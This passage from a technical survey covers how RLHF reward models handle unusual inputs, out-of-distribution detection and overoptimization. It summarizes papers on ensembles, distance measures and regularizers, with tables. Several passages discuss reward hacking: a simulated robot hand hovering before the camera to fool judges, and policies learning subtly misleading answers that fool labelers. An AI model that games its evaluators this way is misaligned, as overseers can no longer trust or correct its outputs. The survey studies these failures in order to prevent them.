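A high value of S is supposed to indicate an unusual input. The table gives the probability that a random translated example has a higher value than a random English one, so 50% is chance:

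| What was translated | Probability of ranking the translated example higher |
|---|---|
| Prompt | 63% |
| Responses | 73% |
| Both | 77% |

This is better than chance but too weak to rely on. With a threshold that classifies 95% of one group correctly, the detector misclassifies roughly 60 to 70% of the other.

The comparison loss can't explain why it works at all. Adding an offset c(x) to both scores multiplies both exponentials by exp c(x), so S falls by exactly c(x). In the earlier example with two prompts, the first model scored the responses to A 4 and 3 and those to B 1 and 0, while the second did the opposite. Both models have the same loss on every comparison, but they give opposite answers about which prompt is more unusual:

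| | S for prompt A | S for prompt B | More unusual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | −4.31 | −1.31 | B |
| Second model | −1.31 | −4.31 | A |

The model's confidence doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the gap between the scores. But when LeVine and colleagues also tested confidence as a detector on scrambled text, it did worse than S, even though training leaves S free.

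The likely reason is that the sum depends mostly on the higher of the two scores, so the detector flags pairs in which both responses score low. A network that scores garbled summaries below good ones will often give low scores to both summaries in a garbled pair. In that case S measures apparent quality, and it detects strange text to the extent that such text looks bad. It would also flag pairs of ordinary but poor summaries. It would miss strange responses with high scores, such as the nonsense in the earlier example, and a policy in training learns to produce such responses.

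(Joint energy-based models use a similar sum as a density, but their training fits it to the data. Here nothing does.)

Raw scores can also shift for reasons unrelated to how unusual an input is. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) changed only the race or gender in a prompt and scored the same response with both versions. A Skywork V2 reward model scored the response about 0.24 higher on average with the white or male version of the prompt. A detector based on S would therefore rate the other versions as slightly more unusual.

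If changing the prompt shifted every response's score by the same amount, only the prompt offset would change, and it would cancel when responses to the same prompt are compared. For race, however, switching from the black to the white version of the prompt raised scores by 0.331 for responses written for the white version and by only 0.153 for responses written for the black version. The difference of 0.178 doesn't cancel, so the switch could change how the two kinds of response rank.

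### Why strange prompts have so little effect

Translating or scrambling only the prompt hardly lowered the reward model's accuracy. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that this is because a dataset rarely contains the same two responses under different prompts. A network can therefore lower its loss on most comparisons by learning which responses look better in general, making little use of the prompt.

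They checked this on a public reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, using two of its training datasets. For each pair of responses, they replaced the prompt with others drawn at random and recalculated the difference between their scores. The differences stayed centered on their original values.

This result is compatible with *Poolwise*, where wrong prompts lowered scores considerably, because a wrong prompt can lower the scores of both responses by a similar amount and leave the gap between them almost unchanged. Different models could also explain some of the discrepancy. *Poolwise* notes that moving a response from prompt x to prompt x′ changes its score partly through the difference between the offsets, c(x) − c(x′). The distinction between the gap and the level of the scores would also explain the results on translated prompts. Accuracy and confidence depend on the gap, so they barely change,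 whereas the detector depends on the level, which can still shift enough to be detected.

Mao and colleagues split the gap between two responses into two parts:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = g(y₁, y₂) + h(x, y₁, y₂).

The prompt-free part, g, is the same for every prompt, and the prompt-related part, h, is what remains. The prompt-free part is chosen so that the average of σ(h) over prompts is one half, which means that h alone favors neither response overall.

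Suppose the same two responses could answer five equally likely prompts. Response y₁ scores 10 points higher than y₂ for one prompt and 1 point lower for each of the other four. The average gap is 1.2 points in favor of y₁, although y₂ scores higher for four of the five prompts. Mao and colleagues avoid the plain average because a single extreme prompt can dominate it. Their condition gives g = −0.49, in favor of y₂.

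To calculate g, a developer needs to know how likely each prompt is, given the two responses. By Bayes' rule,

p(x | y₁, y₂) = p(x) · p(y₁, y₂ | x) / p(y₁, y₂).

The two factors in the numerator are the prompt distribution and the candidate distribution, and the reward model provides neither. Mao and colleagues draw prompts at random and weight each one by the probability that the two responses would be written for it, which they compute or approximate separately. So even measuring how little a reward model's scores depend on the prompt requires information about the input distribution from another source.

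Two experiments show how the prompt-free part can dominate the score. Mao and colleagues trained reward models with 1 billion parameters on comparisons from SHP, a public preference dataset. In one version, the chosen response was longer in 80% of pairs. Ordinary training quickly increased g for pairs in which the longer response had won and decreased it for the others, so the model mostly learned to prefer longer responses.

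In the other version, they took half of the original comparisons and made a copy of each with the winner and loser swapped. They also added a length request to the copy's prompt to match the new label. The prompt asked for a response "as short as possible" if the shorter response now won, and for a long one if the longer response now won. A model that reads the prompt can fit both the originals and the copies. Under ordinary training, however, the prompt-free part dominated and came to favor the responses that had lost in the original data.

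Mao and colleagues then changed the order of training. At each step, they updated the model only on pairs with a small g and put the rest back for later. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench:

| Training data | Ordinary training | Small g first |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response wins 80% of pairs | 50.6% | 55.8% |
| Originals and reversed copies | 46.4% | 51.6% |
| Originals only | 52.0% | – |

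With the new order, the reversed copies did almost no harm. All these models were weak, though. On the harder chat comparisons they all scored about 30%, below the 50% that guessing would give.

### Small changes to ordinary text

Translated and scrambled summaries are extreme cases, and LeVine and colleagues tested only one model. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested 26 reward models on the kind of milder changes that users and language models make every day, five to the prompt and five to the responses. For each comparison, the researchers calculated how much the change lowered the probability that the model gave to the correct choice. They divided the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops to get an effect size. To test whether a drop could be due to chance, they randomly flipped the signs of the individual drops many times and checked how often the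 result was as large as the real one.

The counts below come from their results for the chat comparisons in RM-Bench:

| Change | Part of the input | Models with a significant drop | Largest effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis, such as added quotation marks | Prompt | 2 | 0.31 |
| Extra spaces around punctuation | Prompt | 3 | 0.25 |
| Typing errors | Prompt | 11 | 0.39 |
| Meaningless username at the end | Prompt | 12 | 0.51 |
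| Meaningless web link at the end | Prompt | 13 | 0.53 |
| Longer, more detailed version | Responses | 4 | 0.77 |
| Markdown formatting | Responses | 9 | 0.91 |
| Translation with Markdown formatting | Responses | 11 | 0.70 |
| Synonyms for key words | Responses | 20 | 0.45 |
| Translation | Responses | 22 | 0.74 |

As in the earlier study, changing the responses had more effect than changing the prompts. But prompts mattered too, since adding a meaningless link lowered the confidence of half the models. These findings are compatible because an effect size measures how consistent a drop is, not how large. If a link lowers the probability by 1 percentage point on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the effect size is 0.5, although hardly any choices change.

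Some of the drops may also be justified. Zang and colleagues first describe the changes to the responses as preserving meaning, but later say that synonyms and translation alter the "semantic core". If a clumsy synonym makes a good answer worse, a reward model should be less confident that the answer is better than the alternative. Their results for mathematics and code were much more stable than those for chat and safety, where judgments are more subjective.

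The Skywork V2 model based on Llama became more confident in the correct choice when the responses were longer or had Markdown formatting. The four models with no significant drop were Starling-RM-34B, Tulu 2 DPO 13B and two Skywork models based on Gemma 2 27B.

To see whether these weaknesses matter for training, Zang and colleagues chose five reward models with low effect sizes and five with high ones. With each reward model, they trained one policy on clean prompts and a second on altered prompts, while steering the second towards responses in the altered styles. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' answers, with instructions to ignore style. The larger a reward model's effect size, the less often the second policy won (rank correlation −0.88). With only ten reward models, the exact figure is uncertain, but the pattern suggests that the weaknesses carry over to the policy.

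### When the prompt decides which response is right

A reward model that ignored the prompt would do well on most benchmarks, because the rejected responses are usually worse under any prompt. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark that avoids this. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that vary in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure, and then four prompts, each of which makes a different response the right one. In one task, a prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation suited to teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each prompt has two paraphrases.

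A model that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses in the same order every time, so its top-ranked response would be correct for one prompt in four. Over the four prompts, the correct response would win 3, 2, 1 and 0 of its three comparisons, or half of the 12 in total. The table compares this baseline with some of the 24 models that Zhou and Li tested. The last column shows how often a model gave the same complete ranking for all three versions of a prompt.

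| Model | Correct in pairs | Correct response ranked first | Same ranking for paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking that ignores the prompt | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, asked to rank all four | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, asked to rank all four | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |

Of the 24 models, Skywork V2 got the most pairs correct and Qwen3-235B put the right response first most often, but even they were closer to the fixed ranking than to a perfect score. The implicit rewards of two DPO models did hardly any better or worse than the fixed ranking, with about 55% of pairs correct and the right response first about 30% of the time. The fixed ranking also shows that a stable ranking isn't necessarily a good one. Still, the large language models' rankings changed with the wording far more often than Skywork V2's, even though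 the models were about as accurate.

None of these prompts looks strange, but training data may rarely include comparisons between two good responses where only the prompt determines which is better. So the benchmark tests a gap in the distribution of candidate responses more than in the distribution of prompts. It has no human score for comparison, and language models wrote all the text and decided which response fitted which prompt. Zhou and Li inspected a fifth of the tasks by hand, but some of the reward models' errors could still come from prompts that don't single out one response.

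### Would a generative model make different mistakes?

These results concern reward models that predict which response a person would choose. In *Two Kinds of Generalization*, a 2015 essay, Paul Christiano argued that such a predictor fails on strange inputs in a different way from a model of the things being judged. He imagined two systems that label videos. One predicts which label a person would give. The other models what kind of video goes with each label and chooses the label that fits.

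A system that predicts human labels and a generative system would both label an ordinary video of an apple correctly. Suppose a video shows only a written offer of $100 to anyone who labels it an apple. Some people would take the money, so "apple" may be an accurate prediction of the label. But the generative system would assign this video an extremely low probability among videos of apples.

The difference matters more when something searches for high-scoring inputs. In the earlier example with two normal classes, the conditional model's probability of class +1 keeps rising as the input grows, so a search for the highest probability keeps moving away from the data. The joint model's density for class +1 is highest at 1, in the middle of the ordinary examples. Similarly, changing an image to make a face classifier as confident as possible produces nightmarish patterns, while a diffusion model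 trained on photographs of faces produces realistic faces, because the classifier has learned to separate faces from other things but not what most faces look like.

A reward model can go wrong in two ways that call for different remedies. It can mispredict people's judgments, as it did with the summaries that contained "pls halp". Collecting comparisons on such summaries would correct the mistake. It can also correctly predict judgments that are mistaken. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, because this looked like grasping to the people who judged the videos. More comparisons from the same camera angle would only have reinforced the error.

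A generative model trained on the videos that people had marked as successful would still have the second problem, because hovering hands would be typical successes in its training data. To avoid this, it would have to learn from demonstrations of real grasping or from some other source that the camera angle couldn't affect.

People disagree about how often trained networks would exploit human mistakes. Christiano suggested that a search for the shortest program would tend to find one that predicts the person, while a search for the smallest circuit would tend to find one that models the subject directly. Training a network isn't quite either kind of search. Pessimists point out that a language model's training data includes a lot of text about how people are fooled, so the model needs few examples to learn what fools a labeler. Optimists answer that the KL penalty keeps the policy close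 to ordinary text, where threats and bribes to labelers hardly ever occur. Pessimists reply that subtly misleading answers work better than open bribes anyway. The penalty barely discourages these answers because they look like ordinary text.

The penalty combines the two approaches, since π₀ is a generative model of text and the reward model is a predictor of judgments. But keeping responses typical also limits their quality, because excellent essays are unusual. Defenders of the combined approach say that the aim is to sample from good essays, which requires knowing both what essays are like and which are good. Critics accept this for faces, which are common in photographs, but predict that the approach would fail for things that are rare in the generative model's training data. For example, a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces would be unlikely to produce a convincing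 face, however well a classifier guides it.

The formula for the optimal policy shows how large the penalty on a rare response can be. Suppose the starting model writes an ordinary response with probability 0.01 and a brilliant one with probability 0.000001. With β = 1, the brilliant response has to score 9.2 points higher than the ordinary one before the optimal policy writes it as often. The penalty is the same for a nonsensical response with the same starting probability as the brilliant one. Whether the optimal policy favors the brilliant response over the nonsensical one therefore depends only on the reward model's scores, and both responses are very rare in its training data.

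## What has to be added for a reward model to handle unusual inputs?

A developer worried about unusual inputs may want a reward model that still ranks responses correctly when the text is unlike its training data, or a warning that the text is unusual, so that nobody relies on the score. Meeting one of these goals doesn't guarantee the other. A reward model could rank translated summaries perfectly without giving any sign that they were translated, and a simple language detector would flag every French summary but couldn't rank them.

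### Training the reward model to predict text as well

A standard reward model starts with a random output layer on top of a pretrained network. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, point to earlier theoretical work showing that such a layer can distort the pretrained features during training and lower accuracy on unfamiliar data. They keep the language model's old output layer and put the new one beside it, so that both use the same hidden state. The network then minimizes

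(1 − α) × comparison loss + α × text loss,

where α sets the balance. The text loss they recommend is −log σ(β log π(y | x)), where y is the chosen response, π(y | x) is the probability that the old output layer gives it, and β is a constant. This loss falls as the chosen response becomes more probable, so the hidden states have to remain useful for writing such responses.

The idea came from a game against an adversary, in which the reward model should fit the comparisons while limiting the reward that the best KL-penalized policy could get from it. Under certain assumptions, this goal becomes the sum of the comparison loss, a DPO loss, and a text loss on the chosen responses. The derivation assumes that the scores determine the text probabilities, but the real network has a separate output layer for each. The derivation therefore motivates these losses but doesn't prove that they achieve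 this goal.

Yang and colleagues trained reward models based on Google's Gemma 2B with comparisons from a large collection called Unified-Feedback. They tested them on held-out comparisons from the same collection and on two other datasets:

| Training comparisons | Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Comparison loss only | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
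| 400,000 | Three reward models combined | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| 400,000 | Comparison loss and text loss | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 40,000 | Comparison loss only | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | Three reward models combined | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| 40,000 | Comparison loss and text loss | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

With 400,000 comparisons, the text loss added 1.1 points on the familiar source and 6.4 points on HHH-Alignment. Preserving the pretrained features isn't enough by itself, though. Training only a new output layer on the frozen network gave an accuracy of 63.8% on the familiar source and 66.4% on HHH-Alignment.

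The text loss also helped when the researchers used the reward models' scores to choose among up to 405 responses. They evaluated the chosen responses with another reward model instead of human judges. By that model's scores, the responses chosen with 7-billion-parameter reward models improved by about 1.5 points with the text loss and 0.5 without it.

HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench are only mildly out of distribution. They contain ordinary requests and readable answers from a different source than the training data, so results on them don't show how the method would score a summary that repeats one word forty times.

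### Learning from responses without labels

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, train a generative reward model that reads a prompt and two responses and then predicts the letter A or B. Before it sees any labels, the network learns to write both responses from the prompt, by minimizing

−log π(y₁, y₂ | x).

The model learns to predict which response people prefer only in the second stage. The probability of a comparison has three factors. The first stage fits the candidate distribution, p(y₁, y₂ | x), and the second fits the label factor, but neither fits the input distribution, p(x). The second stage also changes the weights, so the finished model's probabilities for responses may no longer match the candidate distribution.

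The second stage uses label smoothing, which moves a tenth of the target probability from the correct letter to the other one. If d is the logit of the correct letter minus that of the other, the loss becomes

−log σ(d) + 0.1d.

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, which always falls as the gap widens. The second term raises the loss when the gap is very wide, so the loss for a single example is lowest when the gap d is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2.

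Wang and colleagues trained several models on the same 400,000 Unified-Feedback comparisons, starting from Llama 3.1 8B. They included Yang and colleagues' text loss among the alternatives:

| Method | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain discriminative model | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| Discriminative model with text loss | 72.7% | 77.4% | 79.7% |
| Plain generative model | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
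| GRAM | 70.4% | 85.1% | 85.4% |

On RewardBench, GRAM was 11.0 points more accurate than the plain discriminative model and 5.1 points more accurate than the plain generative one. The text loss helped here too, but its benefit evidently depends on the base model. With a smaller Llama model of 3 billion parameters, it lowered accuracy from 68.3% to 65.6% on Unified-Feedback and from 72.8% to 71.2% on RewardBench.

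The plain discriminative model does better than the plain generative model on comparisons from the familiar source (first column) and worse on the rest. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in an earlier test they call preliminary. They suggest that the comparison loss makes it easy for a capable network to overfit, while reading two responses and an instruction together is a harder task that encourages more general solutions. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because the generative model also keeps its pretrained output layer and can compare the responses directly, and either could explain the difference. Both plain models estimate the label given the text, so the result doesn't come from the trade-off between conditional and joint fitting.

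Another experiment kept the labels fixed and changed the unlabeled text. All the models learned from 5,000 labeled comparisons of summaries, and three of them first learned to write 100,000 unlabeled response pairs:

| Unlabeled pairs | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| General, with summaries removed | 67.4% |
| General, including summaries | 71.6% |
| Summaries only | 74.7% |

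Pairs that contained no summaries provided 10.9 of the 18.2 points gained. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from practice with requests and responses in general, and a smaller part from knowing what summaries look like. The experiment didn't separate human writing from text written by language models, so it can't show whether people's writing reveals what they prefer.

More accurate ranking doesn't guarantee a better policy. A follow-up paper, *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), found that a generative reward model ranked responses much better than a discriminative one, but that the advantage largely disappeared when reinforcement learning used the probability of the letter as the reward. After written reasoning, this probability often collapses and is a poor measure of how much better a response is. *RRC* instead has the model compare the policy's responses with one another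 and rewards each by its number of wins. The policy scored 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, when trained with this reward, compared with 35.8% when trained with the probability-based one. The number of wins is a Borda count among the policy's own responses, so the same response can earn a different reward when the other responses change.

### Reconstructing the prompt from the response

Reward models often make too little use of the prompt. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, try to correct this by measuring how much of the prompt's meaning can be recovered from a response. The method works as follows:

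1. Collect 20,000 prompts with four responses each, three of them from different language models.
2. Convert each response into a sparse vector, in which only 192 features are active, and each prompt into an embedding.
3. Train a linear decoder to predict the prompt's embedding from the vector of any of its responses.
4. Let s be the squared distance between the predicted and actual embeddings. A low s means that the response fits the prompt.

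Having several responses per prompt matters because they share a subject but differ in length and tone, so the decoder can predict the embedding for all four only from what they have in common. In a test, s was lower for the original response than for a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of pairs. It distinguished chosen from rejected responses no better than chance (48.7%), so it measures something other than annotator preference.

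Lu and colleagues then train the reward model with the loss

−log σ([r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)] + k · [s(chosen) − s(rejected)]),

where k is a constant. Suppose people prefer the chosen response with log-odds of 0.8, and it fits the prompt better, so that the second term is −0.5. The best-fitting score gap is then 1.3. The finished reward model deliberately departs from the annotators' choices by giving a bonus to responses that fit the prompt.

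For a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, overall accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. It rose from 82.9% to 89.9% on reasoning and from 63.4% to 68.9% on hard chat comparisons, but fell slightly on ordinary chat and safety. A refusal can be the right answer to a dangerous request even if it fits the request poorly, and the researchers had already switched off the bonus for the roughly 7% of training pairs in which the chosen response fit much worse than the rejected one. With a 2-billion-parameter model, the method reached 74.5%, compared with 72.5% for ordinary training and 75.5% for a rival method that adds artificial training pairs.

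Lu and colleagues also tested slightly off-topic answers. They made two longer versions of good responses, one that stayed on topic and one that drifted from the question. The ordinary 9B reward model preferred the on-topic version in 50.0% of cases, and the new one did so in 64.2%.

None of these three methods models how common prompts are. Yang and colleagues' recommended loss models chosen responses given the prompt, and GRAM's first stage models pairs of responses given the prompt. Lu and colleagues' decoder instead predicts the prompt's embedding from the response. If a response could answer two prompts, the squared error is lowest at an average of their embeddings, weighted toward the more frequent prompt. Frequency therefore affects the prediction, but it can't be recovered from the average. It is also the frequency in the decoder's own 20,000 prompts, which come from different datasets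 than the comparisons.

### Disagreement among several reward models

A single reward model's scores don't reliably show when an input is unusual, so a warning has to use other information. One option is to train several reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds and compare their scores. The scores should agree where the data determine them, and may disagree where they depend on the initialization or the order of the data.

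Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine the scores. Suppose five reward models give an ordinary response scores of 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, and give an odd one 0, 1, 1, 2 and 9:

| Combined score | Ordinary response | Odd response |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Lowest of the five | 1.8 | 0 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.99 | −2.72 |

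The mean favors the odd response because of one model's mistake. The other two rules are conservative and favor the ordinary one.

In the experiments, a reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human annotators, and the researchers flipped a quarter of its labels to imitate disagreement. They trained five reward models with 44 million parameters each and used them to choose the best of up to 12,500 responses. As the number of candidates grew, the true quality of the chosen responses eventually began to fall when the researchers used the mean of the five scores, but not when they used the conservative rules. All three rules ended up doing much better than a single reward model, by up to about 75%.

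Overoptimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The conservative rules reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the policy's performance. The variance between the reward models grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on their mean reward, but only about 20% when the reward included a penalty on the variance. Without the variance penalty, the policy moved towards responses on which the models disagreed.

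Prompt offsets complicate the comparison between models. Suppose one reward model scores responses P and Q 2 and 1, and another scores them 5 and 9. The lowest scores are 2 and 1, so P wins. If the second model's offset for this prompt were 10 points lower, its scores would be −5 and −1, and Q would win, although neither model's predictions had changed. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out this problem and add a small penalty on

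[r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected)]²

to the training loss. This pulls the scores of each training pair towards a sum of zero, which makes different models' scores comparable. Like the targets of 1 and 0 described earlier, it doesn't make scores comparable between prompts.

To study where the disagreement comes from, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds and trained five reward models from each. On held-out preference data, reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points. But two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. The preference data evidently left much of their behavior on such responses undetermined.

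Ensembles also worked better when their reward models had different pretraining. With the largest reward models, the summaries chosen by these ensembles beat those of the starting policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may make some of the same errors.

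However, agreement among reward models doesn't show that a score is right. About 8% of the responses in the helpfulness data were lists. After reinforcement learning, roughly half the policy's answers were lists, with the ensemble and with each of three of the five individual reward models. Summaries became about twice as long. All the reward models had learned to reward lists and longer summaries, and they kept doing so far beyond the range in the data.

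A variance penalty may not help, as an extension of the earlier length example shows. Suppose five reward models add 0.009, 0.0095, 0.010, 0.0105 and 0.011 points per word. Their scores barely differ on responses of up to 200 words. On a 5,000-word response, the scores range from 45 to 55, with a mean of 50 and a variance of 12.5. If the penalized score is the mean minus half the variance, this response gets 43.75, while a 200-word response gets about 2. The penalized score would keep rising until about 20,000 words.

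Ensembles also take extra memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) therefore looks for a measure of uncertainty that developers can add to a reward model they have already trained.

### Distance from familiar text

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the ensemble's failure to its lack of any measure of distance from the training data. A common measure of this kind uses a network's hidden vectors. Let μ be the mean vector for a set of familiar texts and S the covariance matrix. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new vector h is

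D² = (h − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ).

This measures each deviation relative to its usual size. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 10 gives a distance of 10 on the first and 1 on the second.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used distance from their helpfulness data to detect harmful requests. A modified version of the Mahalanobis distance worked better than the standard one for every layer and model size they tested. They also took a few harmful requests, copied them until they were as numerous as the ordinary ones, and trained a classifier to separate the two groups. Such a classifier learns to recognize one kind of unusual request, which may not help it recognize another. This work is one of the few attempts to detect unusual prompts and not just unusual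 responses, but it uses a separate detector, not the reward score.

*InfoRM* (2024) adds an information bottleneck to the reward model. This layer compresses the text into a vector, from which the model computes the score. Training increases the vector's information about the preference label and reduces its information about the input. The vector was also meant to help detect overoptimization.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a statistical test. The test uses the mean and covariance of the compressed vectors for the supervised starting model's responses to measure how far the trained policy's responses lie from them. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 labeled as exploiting the reward model lay far from the starting model's responses, while other responses stayed close.

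If the vectors follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, so the developer can calculate how often an ordinary response would be at least as far away. With two dimensions, for example, D² exceeds 9.21 for 1% of ordinary responses. The researchers flag responses beyond that 1% limit and report the share flagged. About 1% of ordinary responses should be flagged, so a much higher share during reinforcement learning is a reason to stop training. They also use the distance as a penalty during training. Unlike the usual KL penalty, it doesn't discourage new wording as long as the compressed vector stays in the familiar region.

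The bottleneck is an odd basis for detecting unusual text, because it removes information about the input. A nonsensical response could differ from ordinary ones only in ways that the layer discards. It would then have much the same vector as an ordinary response, and so a similar score. This may be acceptable in reinforcement learning, because training would do little to favor such a response, but a filter with a fixed threshold could still accept it. The distance is also measured from the starting model's responses, which may differ from the responses in the comparison data.

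### A language model of the training responses

A more direct approach is to estimate how probable a response is under the reward model's own training data. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, do this using a network with two outputs, one for the score and one for the next token. The network has the same layout as Yang and colleagues', and they adopt the same training technique. Yang and colleagues used the second output only to improve the hidden states, but Dai and colleagues also use its predictions to estimate the response's probability.

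Dai and colleagues call a token supported if it has a positive probability of following the preceding text under the distribution of training responses. A response is unsupported if it contains at least one unsupported token. During reinforcement learning, the algorithm estimates the future reward after each token the policy writes. For unsupported tokens, they replace this estimate with the lowest possible value. They prove that if the estimates are exact, the policy keeps improving until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens.

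Dai and colleagues' rule differs from the KL penalty. Suppose the starting model writes a certain token with probability 0.001, but the token is common in the reward model's training responses. If a policy writes it with probability 0.5, the KL penalty is β log 500, or about 6.2β, each time. Their rule adds no penalty, because the reward model was trained on many responses containing the token.

To test whether support matters, the researchers collected responses from all stages of reinforcement learning and paired them with responses from the initial model. A larger reward model provided the correct labels. The trained reward model matched 75.91% of these labels when the response was supported and 58.10% when it was unsupported. Unsupported responses also became more common as training went on. The stage of training could explain part of the gap, since later policies have had more time to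 find the reward model's mistakes.

A neural network's output layer never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so a developer has to choose a small cutoff. An unusual surname in an otherwise ordinary answer could fall below it, but a false or irrelevant answer can consist entirely of tokens that are common in their context.

The next-token distribution also takes the prompt as given. After a strange prompt, the network still predicts tokens for the response, and nothing indicates that the prompt was unusual. A developer could fix this by training the second output on the prompt's tokens as well. Adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens in the prompt x and the response y would then give log p(x) + log p(y | x), an estimate of how common the reward model's whole input is.

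### Would an accurate density be enough?

A detector based on even a perfect estimate of this kind would miss some unusual inputs. Suppose a text consists of 1,000 tokens, each of which is independently "a" with probability 0.6 and "b" with probability 0.4. The most probable text is "a" repeated 1,000 times, which is 1.5⁴⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁰, times as probable as any particular text with 600 a's and 400 b's. A detector that flags improbable texts would not flag it, even though nearly all texts from this source have close to 600 a's and nobody would ever see one made up entirely of a's.

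The developer could also flag texts whose probability is unusually high. That would catch the 1,000 a's, but not a text with 600 a's followed by 400 b's, which has the same probability as a typical mixture.

The problem occurs in real models too. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) reported in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that image models trained on CIFAR10 gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR10 images. The joint energy-based model described earlier had a milder version of this weakness.

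For continuous data, the density also depends on the choice of coordinates, as Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. In the earlier example with two normal classes, input 10 had a far lower density than input 1. If we replace each input with the share of the population that lies below it, the new values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every input has a density of 1 and none looks more unusual than another. This conversion is reversible, so no information is lost.

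Hidden vectors are continuous, so a measure of how unusual they are can depend on the coordinates used to represent them. A response's Mahalanobis distance from the training data stays the same if a network stretches or rotates its hidden space, but not if it bends the space. Two reward models could therefore give every response the same score and still disagree about which responses are far from the training data. The probability of a string of tokens doesn't have this problem, because renaming the tokens leaves it unchanged. But a developer still has to decide whether to count a thousand wordings of one answer as a thousand rare responses or as one common response.

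*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), by Yucen Lily Li, Daohan Lu and colleagues, argues more broadly that detectors built from a classifier's uncertainty or hidden features don't measure whether an input came from another distribution. Uncertainty measures how hard the label is to predict, so a classifier that separates cats from dogs can be confident about an airplane if the picture happens to contain a feature that distinguishes the two animals. Distance between hidden features measures how much two inputs differ in ways that matter for the label.

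The same objection applies to reward models. Five reward models may disagree about two ordinary answers because the comparisons contain little evidence about them, yet agree about the 5,000-word answer because they extrapolate in the same way. The distance in *InfoRM*'s compressed space depends on what predicted preferences in the past. These measures can still be useful, since a developer often cares more about whether the score is wrong than about where the text came from, but they capture the chance of an error only indirectly.

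Even a perfect detector would flag both the brilliant response and the equally rare nonsensical one from the earlier example. Dai and colleagues' rule would give both the lowest value if they contained unsupported tokens. A penalty on distance would lower both scores if the responses were equally far from familiar ones. No rule based only on how common the two responses are could tell them apart. The developer has to ask a person which is better and add the answer to the training data.
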